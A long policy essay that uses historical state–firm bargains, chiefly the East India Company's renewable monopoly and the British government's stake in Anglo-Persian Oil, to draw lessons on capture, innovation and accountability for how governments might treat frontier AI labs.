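# What past bargains between states and national champion firms suggest for frontier AI labs

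## What a state offers a national champion, and what it asks in return

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the leading AI companies slow down together. He asked Washington for a "narrow waiver" of competition law so that they could discuss it, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Governments have made roughly this kind of trade since at least 1600, when the English Crown chartered the East India Company. A government shields a company from rivals, lawsuits or bankruptcy, and in return the company takes on duties that officials think the country needs.

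A national champion is a private or part-private firm that a government favours because it regards the firm's strength as a national interest. Examples include trading companies with their own armies, telephone monopolies and aircraft makers. A bargain is an exchange, written or tacit, in which a state protects a firm and the firm accepts duties to the state. Tacit bargains are harder to study. Officials may choose not to bring a competition case, and the firm may keep open a factory it would rather close, without either side recording that the two decisions are connected. The newest candidates for national champion are the frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

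### The terms

The most valuable thing a state can give is usually monopoly tolerance, a decision to grant a monopoly or not to enforce competition law against one. An antitrust exemption is narrower. It lets several firms cooperate in ways that competition law would otherwise forbid, while they remain rivals in everything else. A state can also promise to buy a firm's output, which makes revenue predictable enough to borrow against, or it can supply money directly through loans, shares, subsidies or a rescue. Finally, it can offer an indemnity, a promise to pay damages that the firm would otherwise owe. Because an indemnity costs the treasury nothing in a year without accidents, legislators find it easy to grant but have trouble estimating its cost.

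In return the firm takes on security obligations, meaning duties to serve defence or national security. It may have to fill military orders before commercial ones (priority supply), keep its work secret, let officials into its premises or systems, or maintain more capacity than its ordinary customers need. Some of these duties are much heavier than others, so a list of them can overstate the burden on the firm. Spare capacity costs money every year, while priority supply costs little until there is a war. Secrecy may be no burden at all, because the rules that hide a company's work from foreign intelligence services also hide it from competitors, critics and sometimes the courts.

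States have tried many ways of holding firms to their side of the bargain. A charter with an expiry date forces the firm to seek renewal. Under rate regulation, a commission sets the firm's prices, which requires examining its costs. Governments have appointed directors to company boards, and some have kept a golden share, an often tiny shareholding that carries a veto over certain decisions. A consent decree is a court-approved settlement that binds a firm to stated conduct without a trial verdict. A performance condition is a measurable target that a firm must meet to keep its protection.

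Charters and decrees differ in what happens if officials do nothing. A firm loses its protection when its charter expires unless it persuades a legislature to act, whereas a firm that breaches a decree keeps its protection unless a government lawyer persuades a judge to act. A busy or timid government will therefore get more out of a charter.

These bargains end in several ways. The firm's protection may lapse, or the state may take over its functions, as Britain took over the East India Company's government of India in 1858. A court may supervise the firm's break-up, as happened with the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. Some bargains stop mattering because new technology replaces what the champion provided.

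Whether a bargain was good depends on how it affected accountability, safety culture, innovation and capture, as well as on whether the firm delivered the ships or telephones. Accountability is the ability of courts, legislatures, regulators or the public to find out what a firm did and hold it responsible. Secrecy makes it harder for them to find out, and indemnity makes it harder to hold the firm responsible. Safety culture is the set of habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger, even when doing so reduces output. Protection could strengthen or weaken it. A firm that faces no price war can afford more inspectors, but a firm with no rivals and no lawsuits has fewer reasons to hire them. Innovation and capture each have a body of economic theory behind them.

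### Capture

A regulator or government office is captured when it serves the firm it oversees instead of the public. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He starts from the power to coerce, which only the state has. That power can make a firm rich, so firms compete for its use by offering campaign money, jobs and votes, without anyone having to take a bribe. Each consumer loses too little from any one favour to make finding out about it worthwhile. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, connect this step to Mancur Olson's work on collective action, which explained why a few parties with large stakes organise more easily than many with small ones.

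Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from the state: direct subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in support of complementary ones), and legally enforced price-fixing. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, because a cash subsidy would soon attract newcomers to share it. One of his examples was the quota that the United States then placed on oil imports, officially to ensure enough domestic oil in a war. Stigler estimated that the quota cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, and thought the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that if defence had been the aim, a tariff would have achieved it more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the profits that the quotas gave to refiners.

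That comparison is useful well beyond oil. Whenever a government justifies protection on security grounds, one can ask whether a cheaper form would have provided the same security, and who gained from the government choosing the more expensive one.

Stigler accepted that firms do not get everything they want. Governments spread favours among firms. Under the first oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Official procedure is also slow and costs money, and it lets outsiders into the industry's affairs. But Stigler's "as a rule" was still too strong. Within a decade of his article, Congress and the agencies had deregulated airlines and trucking, in part against the industries' resistance, and had imposed environmental and safety rules that the affected firms fought. Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, proposed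 a revision, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes at length. He argues that industries often resist the creation of a regulator but, once they have lost that fight, usually come to play a large part in how it works.

If Peltzman is right, the terms of a bargain when it is signed are a poor guide to its terms twenty years later. Carrigan and Coglianese caution that Stigler assumed an industry's interest and the public's were opposed, and gave little thought to rules that might serve both. A bargain with a national champion is supposed to serve both, so the firm's profit from it doesn't prove capture. Better evidence would be a government office that stopped asking for what the firm had promised, or kept defending the firm's protection after the reason for it had gone.

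### Monopoly as a source of research

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the best-known case for large, dominant firms in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought price competition among makers of the same product mattered much less than competition from new products and methods, which destroy old firms along with their markets. Developing new products and methods is expensive and risky, but a firm with market power has profits to pay for the work and some assurance that imitators will not immediately take the proceeds. On this view, a government that breaks up a dominant firm to lower prices may lose the innovations that firm would have produced.

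In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow reached the opposite result about incentives, at least for one kind of invention. To use invented numbers, suppose that buyers take 100 − P units of a product when its price is P dollars, that each unit costs $60 to make, and that an invention would cut the cost to $50. In a competitive industry, the price is $60 and buyers take 40 units. An inventor can license the method to all the producers for just under $10 a unit and earn about $400. If one firm controls the whole industry, it charges $80 before the invention, sells 20 units and makes $400. Afterwards it charges $75, sells 25 units and makes $625. The invention is worth only $225 to the monopolist because it restricts output and so has fewer units on which to save.

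The result applies only to cheaper ways of making an existing product, and to a monopolist who has no fear that someone else will get there first. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later theoretical paper, finds that the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product that competes with the old one. A monopolist selling both can set the two prices together, while a newcomer has to compete with the old product. But a new product also eats into the monopolist's existing sales, which weakens its incentive to innovate. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, a 2024 speech she gave as head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, Lina Khan cited Kodak, where an engineer invented a portable digital camera in the 1970s but the company held back partly to protect its existing business.

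Schumpeter and Arrow disagree less than the textbook pairing suggests, because they describe firms in different positions. Schumpeter's dominant firm keeps inventing because an outsider might make its product worthless, and this threat matters even before a rival appears. Arrow's monopolist is secure. A state that shuts out competitors to protect its champion moves the firm from Schumpeter's position to Arrow's. The firm still has profits that could pay for research, but the research is much less urgent. Whether it keeps inventing will depend on other things, such as an obligation to fund a laboratory or a government customer that keeps asking for better equipment.

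### When neither side can walk away

Every way of enforcing a bargain depends on a threat, and protecting a firm tends to weaken that threat. Suppose a government buys an essential part from a single firm and catches it cheating. Cancelling the contract would hurt the firm, but it would also leave the government without the part until a new supplier had built a plant and trained its staff. If that loss would outweigh anything the punishment could achieve, officials will not cancel. The firm's managers can work this out too, so the threat no longer changes what anyone does.

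An accident in Louisiana suggests how large such a loss could be. In 2021, Khan recounted, a spark destroyed the only factory in North America that made black powder, an explosive that has no substitute and hundreds of military uses, including in mortar shells and Tomahawk missiles. No defence official would have closed that plant to punish its owner, whatever the owner had done.

The state and its national champion depend on each other. A factory that makes only missile parts has one lawful customer at home, and a firm that has sunk billions into such factories cannot easily threaten to leave. In practice, the side that can better withstand a long dispute has the advantage, and a government facing an election or a war is often less able to withstand one.

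Foreign governments may also find the arrangement useful. Khan argued that Boeing, once it was the only American maker of large airliners, risked becoming too big to fail and giving China leverage, because China could make its aircraft orders conditional on American policy. Her speech advocated enforcing competition law, which was her job, but one can reject that conclusion and still accept her reasoning that a state that needs a firm to stay strong has to worry about anyone who could weaken it.

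A regulator that can punish a firm only by closing it has, for most purposes, no usable penalty. The state can address this in two ways. It can keep a second supplier in business, which costs money even in years when the state doesn't need one, so that the threat to close the champion remains believable. It can also rely on smaller penalties that it can realistically impose, such as a fine, the removal of a manager or a veto over one decision.

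### How much a few cases can prove

The historical bargains that scholars know best are a small and unusual sample, but people draw confident lessons from them, as Khan did in her speech. During the 1970s, American officials pursued competition suits against IBM, begun in 1969, and AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, begun in 1974, while Europe and Japan protected their own champions. Khan credited the American choice with helping to bring about the personal computer and the telecommunications revolution, and noted that the protected foreign firms fell behind. She may be right, but the United States also had a much larger home market than Japan or any European country, and its military bought electronics on a scale none of them could match. The effect of the lawsuits is hard to separate from these advantages, since nobody can observe the same decade without the suits.

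More data would not automatically solve the problem. Stigler tested his theory on the truck-weight limits of 48 American states in the early 1930s. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where the average railway haul was longer. He attributed this to the railways' influence, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances and railways with long hauls had less reason to oppose them. Carrigan and Coglianese report Daniel Carpenter's rival explanation that long hauls may simply be more common in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. If a regression on 48 states could not separate capture from public-spirited rule-making, counting cases among a handful of firms spread over four centuries will not do so either.

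A few cases can refute a general claim, since one well-documented exception is enough to disprove that monopolies never invent or that regulators always give in. Letters, minutes and testimony can also establish the order of events, such as whether an agency dropped a demand before or after the firm threatened to stop deliveries. That order is evidence about causes that a correlation doesn't provide. When the same failure occurs at a spice-trading company and a reactor operator, the technology is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Success in one industry is weaker evidence that the same terms will work in another. A term that worked for a telephone network, whose product changed slowly and whose costs a commission could audit, may not work for a firm whose product changes every few months.

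The choice of cases is also biased. Historians write about bargains that left records, and lawsuits, bankruptcies and parliamentary inquiries leave more of them than quiet arrangements that gave both sides what they wanted, so the known cases probably look worse than the full set. Secrecy can have the opposite effect. Where a firm's main duty was to keep silent, its mistakes may still be classified, so an absence of known accidents is weak evidence that its managers were careful.

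## The East India Company and its renewable monopoly, 1600 to 1858

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants the sole English right to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, an area that included all of maritime Asia. The grant was "a privilege for fifteen years", according to the state papers reproduced on British History Online. The Crown could end it on two years' notice if the trade did not seem to profit the kingdom, or renew it for another fifteen years if it did. Any other English merchant who traded there risked imprisonment and the loss of his ship and cargo.

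The arrangement cost Elizabeth almost nothing, because 101 subscribers put up £30,133 for the first voyage. She wanted England to have a share of the Asian trade that the Dutch were fighting to take from Portugal, then under the Spanish Crown, but she could not afford to keep fleets and garrisons in Asia. No court or ambassador could protect a merchant there, and rival Europeans settled commercial disputes with guns. A company big enough to arm its ships and bargain with Asian rulers had to spend heavily before it earned anything, and the monopoly gave investors a reason to put up the money.

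The 1600 charter did not give the merchants the explicit rights to wage war and conduct diplomacy that their Dutch competitors received, according to the commentary in *Charter of the East India Company*. In 1661 Charles II let the Company send out warships, build forts, judge the people living in its settlements, and make war or peace with non-Christian peoples. In 1686 James II added the rights to coin money and to apply martial law on its ships in wartime.

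### Trying to regulate a company that cannot be closed quickly

In 1609 James I replaced the Company's fifteen-year term with a perpetual charter, which the Crown could end on three years' notice if the trade harmed the nation. The notice period became an obstacle in February 1692, when the House of Commons asked William III to dissolve the Company and create another. *An Account of Some Transactions in the Honourable House of Commons* (1693), a pamphlet hostile to the Company, reprints his answer. His judges had told him that the Company could keep trading during the three years and that he could not let a successor trade until they had passed. He feared that directors under notice would be "less solicitous of promoting the true interest and advantage of the Trade", since they would not be there to benefit.

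So he tried to regulate the Company instead. In March 1692 its shareholders had formally agreed to accept whatever rules he thought fit, in a declaration printed in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 10*. But when the Privy Council sent 32 proposals, the directors rejected almost all the important ones. The Council wanted the Company to deliver 500 tons of saltpetre a year to the Crown on request, at a fixed price, and to limit the life of its joint stock (the shareholders' pooled capital) to 21 years.

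Saltpetre made up 60 to 75 percent of gunpowder by weight, according to James Frey's *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain* (2009), and England could not produce enough. Its saltpetre men dug up private property to find more, causing resentment that imports from India eventually relieved, according to *Saltpeter*, Ohio State University's summary of a book by the historian David Cressy. The Company's directors said they had always sold to the Crown as cheaply as they could afford. They also said that they had held about 3,000 tons when the war with France began, and that under a fixed quota England would have had less than a quarter as much.

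The directors had a better argument against the 21-year limit, which they compared to making a man plant a great orchard and remove his trees after 21 years. They had spent between £250,000 and £300,000 on their fortified settlement at Bencoolen in Sumatra, and expected to keep building there for another twenty or thirty years. A company has good reason not to build a fort that it will lose before recovering the cost. The usual remedy is to make the next holder of the monopoly buy the previous holder's assets at a fair price. The Council had proposed something similar for the existing forts, with neutral valuers setting the price before a reorganised company took them over. The directors were unwilling to give up the forts on those terms either.

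Then the Company missed the first instalment of a new tax on its stock, and by law its charters became void. The replacement it obtained in October 1693 allowed the Crown to revoke everything if the Company refused any rule made before 29 September 1694. Within a year the Company had accepted the 21-year limit, a £10,000 ceiling on new subscriptions and a public register of share transfers. In 1692, when the government still needed their consent, the directors had called a similar ceiling on shareholdings "notoriously prejudicial to the Nation". They gave in after the charters lapsed because they needed the government's signature on a new one.

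That weakness also gave the Company reason to pay bribes for the signature. Sir Josiah Child, the merchant who dominated the Company, secured the 1693 charter with large bribes. Two years later the Commons sent Sir Thomas Cooke, a member of Parliament who had been the Company's governor in 1693, to the Tower of London for refusing to account for the money. The Commons had already ordered the Company in December 1693 to hand over a statement of its stock and debts and a list of its shareholders, according to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*.

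The October charter does not oblige the Company to supply saltpetre, but the Company later took on that obligation. The National Archives catalogue describes a later letter from the Ordnance Office, which bought the Crown's munitions, as concerning "the Company's supply of 500 tons of saltpetre". Before then, the directors' assurances had not been enough. *An Act for the Importation of Salt-Petre for One Yeare* (1694, British History Online) opened imports for twelve months to supply the navy, the army and merchant ships, and set a penalty for selling above £70 a ton. Wartime losses at sea may explain the shortage better than any bad faith by the Company.

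Parliament later made the Company offer an extra 5,000 bags of saltpetre at each half-yearly sale, for no more than £31 a ton in peace and £40 in war, according to a notice in The Gazette. By then supply was no longer the problem, because the conquest of Bengal had given Britain control of about 70 percent of the world's saltpetre production, by Frey's estimate. The state got what it wanted from the bargain on gunpowder.

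### What the renewals cost

In January 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless Parliament legislated otherwise. A royal charter was no longer enough to protect the Company's monopoly, and the Company had to deal with ministers who needed money for wars. It offered £700,000 for a statutory monopoly. Charles Montagu, the chancellor of the exchequer, wanted £2 million, and in 1698 he found a rival group that would help raise it. Most of the lenders formed a new English Company, which would have the exclusive right to the trade once the old Company's rights ran out in 1701.

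| Year | What the state granted | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| 1698 | The trade, to subscribers to a new loan | £2 million, lent at 8 percent |
| 1707 | Exclusive trade until 1726 | A further £1.2 million, lent without interest |
| 1730 | An extension | £200,000 without interest, and a cut from 5 to 4 percent on the earlier loans |
| 1744 | An extension to 1780 | More than £1 million, lent at 3 percent |
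| 1767 | Two years' possession of the revenues of Bengal | £400,000 a year |
| 1769 | Five more years of the same | £400,000 a year, and a quota of British exports |
| 1781 | Trade until three years' notice, which could not begin before March 1791 | £400,000, and three-quarters of profits left after an 8 percent dividend |

The old Company survived by buying into its rival. It subscribed £315,000 to the 1698 loan, which gave it a right to trade under the new scheme, and it still had the ships, forts and experienced staff that the newcomers lacked. The two companies agreed to combine in 1702 and completed the merger in 1709. The country had one monopoly again within about ten years of Montagu selling the same trade a second time.

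Most of these payments were loans, so they tied the two sides together as debtor and creditor. The state paid £160,000 a year in interest on the £2 million lent in 1698, and after 1707 it paid the same amount on £3.2 million. The old Company had obtained an Act keeping it in existence until the government repaid the whole £2 million. In 1711 Parliament provided that the merged Company would keep its privileges even after repayment.

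The economic historian Dan Bogart (2015) argues in *'There can be no Partnership with the King'* that unstable government and weak public finances held the Company back until the middle of the eighteenth century. He traces the repeated renegotiation of its privileges and uses regressions to study how political instability, war and the state's fiscal capacity affected its investment in shipping. Tonnage is a sensible measure because a ship took years to earn back its cost, so an owner who doubted that the monopoly would last had reason to put off building.

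They had many reasons for doubt in the seventeenth century. Charles I licensed a competing group under Sir William Courten while the Company's exclusive charter was still in force. Oliver Cromwell won the Company £85,000 in compensation from the Dutch, borrowed £50,000 of it for the state, and issued a new charter in 1657. No copy of that charter survives, possibly because nobody wanted evidence that they had accepted favours from Cromwell after the monarchy returned in 1660. Child persuaded James II to become a shareholder, which helped until the Revolution of 1688 removed James and encouraged the Company's enemies.

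Bogart and Del Angel (2019), in *Monarchs, institutional change, and the trade of the English East India Company*, put the turning point earlier than the 2015 paper does. They treat a change of monarch as a shock to the Company in the 1600s, when kings could impose forced loans and extraordinary taxes, but not in the 1700s, when Parliament constrained them. Both accounts can be right, because the Company could still face demands from a new chancellor of the exchequer after it no longer had to fear a new king. Few monarchs died or lost the throne in those two centuries, however, and several successions fell close to wars, which disrupted shipping anyway. The broad finding that a government short of money is an unreliable protector therefore rests at least as much on the history of the negotiations as on the statistics.

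### Bengal, famine and rescue

In 1765, after its armies had won control of Bengal, the Company obtained from the Mughal emperor the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. It now controlled the taxes and the army, while the nawab, a powerless local ruler, kept responsibility for criminal justice. Taxpayers in these provinces had no say in the Company, whose shareholders met in London.

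Those shareholders heard about the new revenues and raised their dividend from 6 percent to 10 percent in 1766 and 12½ percent in 1767. Meanwhile, their employees in India were getting rich privately. Early in the century, official salaries had been £10 a year for a clerk and £80 for a member of a governing council. A Commons committee later counted about £5.9 million that Indian princes and others in Bengal had handed over between 1757 and 1766, excluding a grant to Robert Clive, the commander who had won the province.

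Parliament opened an inquiry into the East India Company in November 1766. The Company's trading monopoly still had more than a decade to run, but nobody had settled whether a private company could own a province. Ministers left that question open and charged the Company £400,000 a year to keep the province's revenues. They also overrode the Company's latest dividend increase and capped dividends at 10 percent, but an agreement in 1769 allowed higher dividends again. That agreement reduced the Company's annual payment to the government if its dividend fell below 10 percent, so the Treasury had a financial interest in the Company paying large dividends that it could not afford.

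The Company owed more than £6 million and maintained an army of about 30,000. In 1770 famine struck Bengal and killed, by the traditional estimate, a third or more of its people. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that net revenue in 1771 had exceeded that of 1768 despite the famine. The Company's collectors had kept the total up by taking more from the survivors, and no court or legislature with the power to stop them was accountable to anyone in Bengal.

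The Company's insolvency finally moved Parliament to act. A banking panic in June 1772 made credit scarce, and in July the directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they had to pay over the next three months. In August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save the Company. If North had let it fail, he would have lost its annual payments of £400,000 and had to find another way of governing Bengal. In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million at 4 percent and suspended the annual payments. In return, Parliament capped dividends at 6 percent until the loan was repaid and required the Company to submit accounts to the Treasury every six months.

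Some of the politicians deciding these terms had money in the Company. Clive and Sir George Colebrooke, the Company's chairman during the crisis, both sat in the Commons, which rejected a motion condemning Clive in 1773. Speculators had also been trading shares to gain votes at the Company's meetings. Parliament tried to stop them in 1767 by making buyers wait six months before voting, and in 1773 it lengthened the wait to a year and doubled the minimum holding for a vote to £1,000.

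### The repairs

The Regulating Act of 1773 named a governor-general and four councillors to govern Bengal and gave them authority over the other settlements' wars and treaties. It banned them from taking presents or trading privately, and paid the governor-general £25,000 a year so that he would have less reason to do either. In London, the directors had fourteen days to pass letters about revenue to the Treasury and letters about civil and military affairs to a secretary of state. A new royal court in Calcutta could hear complaints accusing British subjects and the Company's employees of oppression.

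Much of this worked badly. Hastings, the first governor-general, had only one of the council's five votes, and three of his colleagues usually opposed him. The Act left unclear whether the court or the council had the last word, and in one case the council's troops drove off a sheriff trying to enforce the court's writ. In 1781 Parliament settled the dispute largely in the council's favour, exempting the governor-general and council from the court's jurisdiction for most official acts and removing tax collection from its reach. The people of Bengal thus lost much of the legal remedy they had gained eight years earlier, including over tax collection, where they most needed it.

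The shareholders remained a problem too. In 1782 the Commons called for Hastings's recall, but the shareholders kept him in office against the wishes of their own directors. Charles James Fox then proposed to put the Company under seven commissioners, initially named by Parliament, who would control every appointment in India. His opponents said the bill was a scheme to give those jobs to his friends, and George III had it defeated in the Lords. William Pitt's Act of 1784 instead created a Board of Control of six ministers and privy councillors. The Board could read all the Company's papers and rewrite its orders on government, war and revenue, and the shareholders could no longer overturn a decision it had approved. The reform was sensible, but it passed partly because it let the directors keep the Company's most valuable favours, the appointments in India.

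From 1793 the Company's charter came before Parliament every twenty years. The first renewal changed little. In 1813 Parliament opened the trade with India to other British merchants but left the Company its monopoly of the China trade, and in 1833 it ended the Company's commerce altogether. Parliament took both steps without a collapse like that of 1772, but it was after insolvency, costly wars and, in 1857, rebellion that it changed how the Company governed. One likely reason is that British merchants who wanted to enter the trade could prepare for a known date and lobby members of Parliament, while Indians under Company rule had no vote in Britain, and Parliament paid attention to their losses mainly when these caused a scandal or cost the Treasury money.

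The last Charter Act, in 1853, ended the directors' control of appointments by opening the civil service to competitive examination. It also set no new term, so Parliament could transfer the government of India to the Crown in 1858 without waiting for an expiry date. The Company existed until 1874, but without trade, an army or territory.

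## Government seats on the boards of Anglo-Persian Oil and RCA, 1914 to 1932

Parliament had controlled the East India Company through charters, loans and a supervising board. Forty years after that company closed, British ministers tried to control a firm by buying most of it. In May 1914 they agreed to put £2.2 million into the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a British firm with the right to look for oil across about half a million square miles of Persia, now Iran. The Spectator (1914) reported that the money bought £2 million of ordinary shares, £1,000 of preference shares and £199,000 of debentures (loans to the company). The government came to own 51 percent of the ordinary shares and could appoint two directors, according to Gibson's *British Strategy and Oil, 1914-1923* (2012).

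### Why the navy wanted shares

Oil made better warships than coal. By Gibson's figures, the navy's last coal-burning destroyers cost £106,000 each, while a later oil-fired class performed about as well for £86,000. But Britain mined its own coal and imported 93 percent of its fuel oil, and a ship built to burn only oil could never switch to coal. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, argued for buying a stake in Anglo-Persian in the Commons on 17 June 1914, as recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914).

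He complained about peacetime oil prices. Standard Oil and Royal Dutch Shell dominated the market, and the navy was paying more than double what it had paid a few years earlier. He conceded that growing demand explained part of the rise. He was not worried about running out of oil in a war, when he said Britain could get it from almost anywhere if it paid enough and controlled the seas.

The Admiralty had first planned only a supply contract, which Churchill said would run for twenty years. (Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* gives thirty.) Officials then saw that a contract of that size would make the company far more valuable, and asked why the state should not share in the gain by owning part of it. The contract would cover less than half of the navy's needs, at a price that varied with the company's profits. Churchill argued that if the navy paid too much, the Treasury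 would recover the money as a shareholder. His argument ignored the other shareholders. With 51 percent of the ordinary shares, the Treasury could expect to recover only about half of any overpayment, and only through dividends.

The company needed the money because, although it had found oil in 1908, dividends were too distant to attract more private investors. The likely alternative was a takeover by Royal Dutch Shell. Officials distrusted Shell because its majority owners were Dutch and the Netherlands, they thought, might side with Germany. Gibson says this fear proved unfounded. The Admiralty had also been involved with the Persian venture from early on. Ernest Pretyman, who had chaired its oil committee, told the Commons that he had recruited Lord Strathcona as a backer about ten years before, and that Strathcona had asked only whether the enterprise was in the interest of the navy.

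Few speakers objected to the state owning shares. Ramsay MacDonald, for the Labour party, welcomed the purchase as a blow against the oil trusts and wanted the government to compete in selling petrol too. But he worried about Persia, saying that commercial concessions had "a very unhappy knack, in the course of time, of becoming territorial acquisitions". George Lloyd, a Conservative who had reported on the region's trade for the government, pointed out that the working wells lay outside the British zone of influence and that warships could not defend them. John Dillon, an Irish Nationalist, predicted that British troops would follow the investment. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, answered that two brigades could protect the pipeline if the worst happened, and that Britain already had trade in southern Persia to protect. He had not consulted the Persian government, because the concession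 it had granted years before had not changed.

John Gretton, another Conservative, pointed out that the agreement gave the government a say in the company's policy but not in its ordinary business, so the company would still charge its other customers the highest prices they would pay. He also objected that ministers wanted MPs to approve a supply contract without knowing the price.

The Commons approved the purchase by 254 votes to 18, according to a cable report on Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The terms included a secret price. Within a fortnight an MP asked why the Admiralty's map, which MPs had when they voted, showed the Chiasurkh oil area in Persia when a boundary settlement had assigned it to Turkey the previous November. Hansard (1914) records Churchill's reply that Persia had kept possession until the middle of June.

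The war began seven weeks after the debate. By the end of November, Indian Army troops had captured Basra, near the Persian oilfields, and Gibson judges that protecting those fields was oil's main effect on British military strategy in the first part of the war. The shares did not make Britain self-sufficient in oil, and its main wartime supplier was the United States. A shortage in 1917 persuaded officials that they could not rely on buying oil in the market during a war. By 1923 they had concluded that controlling the land that held the oil mattered more than the nationality of the companies that pumped it.

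### The letter that narrowed the veto

On paper the two government directors were formidable, since either could veto any decision of the board. The other directors could appeal to the Treasury and the Admiralty, which had appointed the two in the first place. But on 20 May 1914, the day the two sides concluded the agreement, the Treasury sent the company a letter saying when it would use the veto. Hansard (1929) prints the text. The government would intervene only on "matters of general policy", of which the letter gave four examples:

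- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the business or a change in its status
- new drilling and the siting of wells
- sales of fuel to foreigners, or unusually long contracts with anyone else, that might endanger deliveries to the navy

The Treasury refused to make this promise binding but told the company to treat it as an assurance and to use it at the coming shareholders' meetings. Private investors still had to approve the deal, and they had reason to fear a majority owner that was also the largest customer. Without such a promise, the government could have used its votes to buy oil cheaply at their expense.

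The promise also limited what the public got from the investment. Ministers had described the letter to Parliament in general terms in 1914 but published it only in March 1929, when motorists were complaining about petrol prices and MPs wanted the government to make the company cut them. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, replied that British prices were no higher than world prices, and cited the letter as a reason not to interfere. One MP protested that the country was "absolutely at the mercy of some outside bodies" for its petrol, although the state had been the majority owner of an oil company for fifteen years. Churchill, by then chancellor of the exchequer, also took questions in the exchange. The promise he had made in 1914 to free the navy from the oil trusts did not cover motorists.

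### What the directors did

The government's directors on Anglo-Persian's board did very little that Parliament could see. In 1918 an MP complained that ministers had made no statement about the investment since 1914, and the chancellor, Andrew Bonar Law, referred him to the company's annual reports and its chairman's speeches (Hansard, 1918). In 1922 another chancellor explained that the directors consulted the Treasury or the Admiralty "when they require instructions" (Hansard, 1922). The directors therefore decided when to consult the government, and officials who heard nothing from them had no particular reason to ask.

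By December 1919, three of the men who had prepared the purchase sat on the company's board (Hansard 1919). Sir Edmond Slade, the admiral whose commission had vouched for the oilfields, was vice-chairman. Sir Frederick Black, once head of the Admiralty's contracts department, was a managing director. Lord Southborough, who had negotiated the finance as Sir Francis Hopwood, was a director. Lord Inchcape represented both the Treasury and the Admiralty on the board, without pay. The company had good reason to hire people who understood its largest customer, and their moves do not prove capture, but the officials best able to judge whether the company was keeping its side of the bargain now worked for it.

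### How Britain became tied to the company in Iran

The original concession promised Persia 16 percent of the company's net profits. The Persian government distrusted the company's calculation of those profits, and a dispute in 1932 led to a new concession in 1933, negotiated under the League of Nations, as the historian Beck recounts. Persia would now get four shillings for each ton of oil and a fifth of the dividends above a threshold. *The obsolescing bargain model and oil* (Abdelrehim and Toms, 2017) uses the company's accounts to work out who received its profits from then on. The British government's portion below includes taxes as well as its share as an owner.

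| Year | Profit | Iran | British government | Other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | £8.0 million | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| 1945 | £13.8 million | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| 1947 | £37.2 million | 19% | 58% | 23% |
| 1950 | £83.6 million | 19% | 64% | 16% |

British taxes on company profits caused most of the change after 1945. The government also asked firms to hold down dividends so that they would invest more at home. The company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, kept its dividend unchanged for three years after 1947 on the chancellor's direct instructions, although Iran's income depended partly on that dividend. The British state could therefore control the company through tax and dividend policies that applied to British firms generally, and had not needed to buy shares to do so.

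When Iran asked for better terms, the company answered that British taxes were a matter for the British government, and it refused to let Iranian officials inspect its books. Iranian negotiators thought this distinction between company and government was false, and called the company "the British Government under another form". They were right about the money, because Britain, as both owner and tax collector, gained from every pound that Iran did not get. This made Britain a poor judge of how much the company should concede to keep its oilfields. Some have proposed that the US government hold shares in AI labs, and foreign customers might be similarly suspicious of a lab it partly owned. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares oil concessions with the AI systems that firms now sell to governments, and notes one large difference, which is that oil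 companies came for a resource in the host's ground, while AI companies offer to supply the resource.

In March 1951 both houses of Iran's parliament approved the principle of nationalising the oil industry. Britain had by then held a majority of the company's ordinary shares and two seats on its board for 37 years. Even so, on 12 April the Treasury wrote to ask the company for "mutual consultation in good time" about anything likely to affect the company's position in Iran. Hansard (1977) prints the letter, which did not change the 1914 terms.

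The nationalisation law took effect on 1 May. Later that month, Britain sued Iran in the International Court of Justice, claiming its own right to have the company treated according to international law. The court decided in 1952 that it had no jurisdiction, because the concession was a contract between Iran and the company, to which Britain was not a party. In August 1953, the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow Mohammad Mosaddegh, the prime minister who had carried out the nationalisation. A consortium took over running the oilfields in 1954, and the company, renamed British Petroleum, received a 40 percent share of the consortium.

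MacDonald and Dillon had broadly foreseen what happened, but the government's shares were only one cause. British ministers believed that much of the world economy depended on Iranian oil, and they would probably have fought for a wholly private company with the same refinery. The United States owned no shares and joined the coup largely because it feared communism.

### An American company for American radio

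The US Navy gained a national champion in radio in 1919 without buying any shares. General Electric (GE) was about to sell its Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance radio transmitters of the time, to the British Marconi company, which wanted exclusive use of them. Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and US naval officers feared that it would dominate international radio too. In April 1919 Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper asked GE's managers to refuse the sale. They appealed to the managers' patriotism and suggested that GE set up an American radio company instead.

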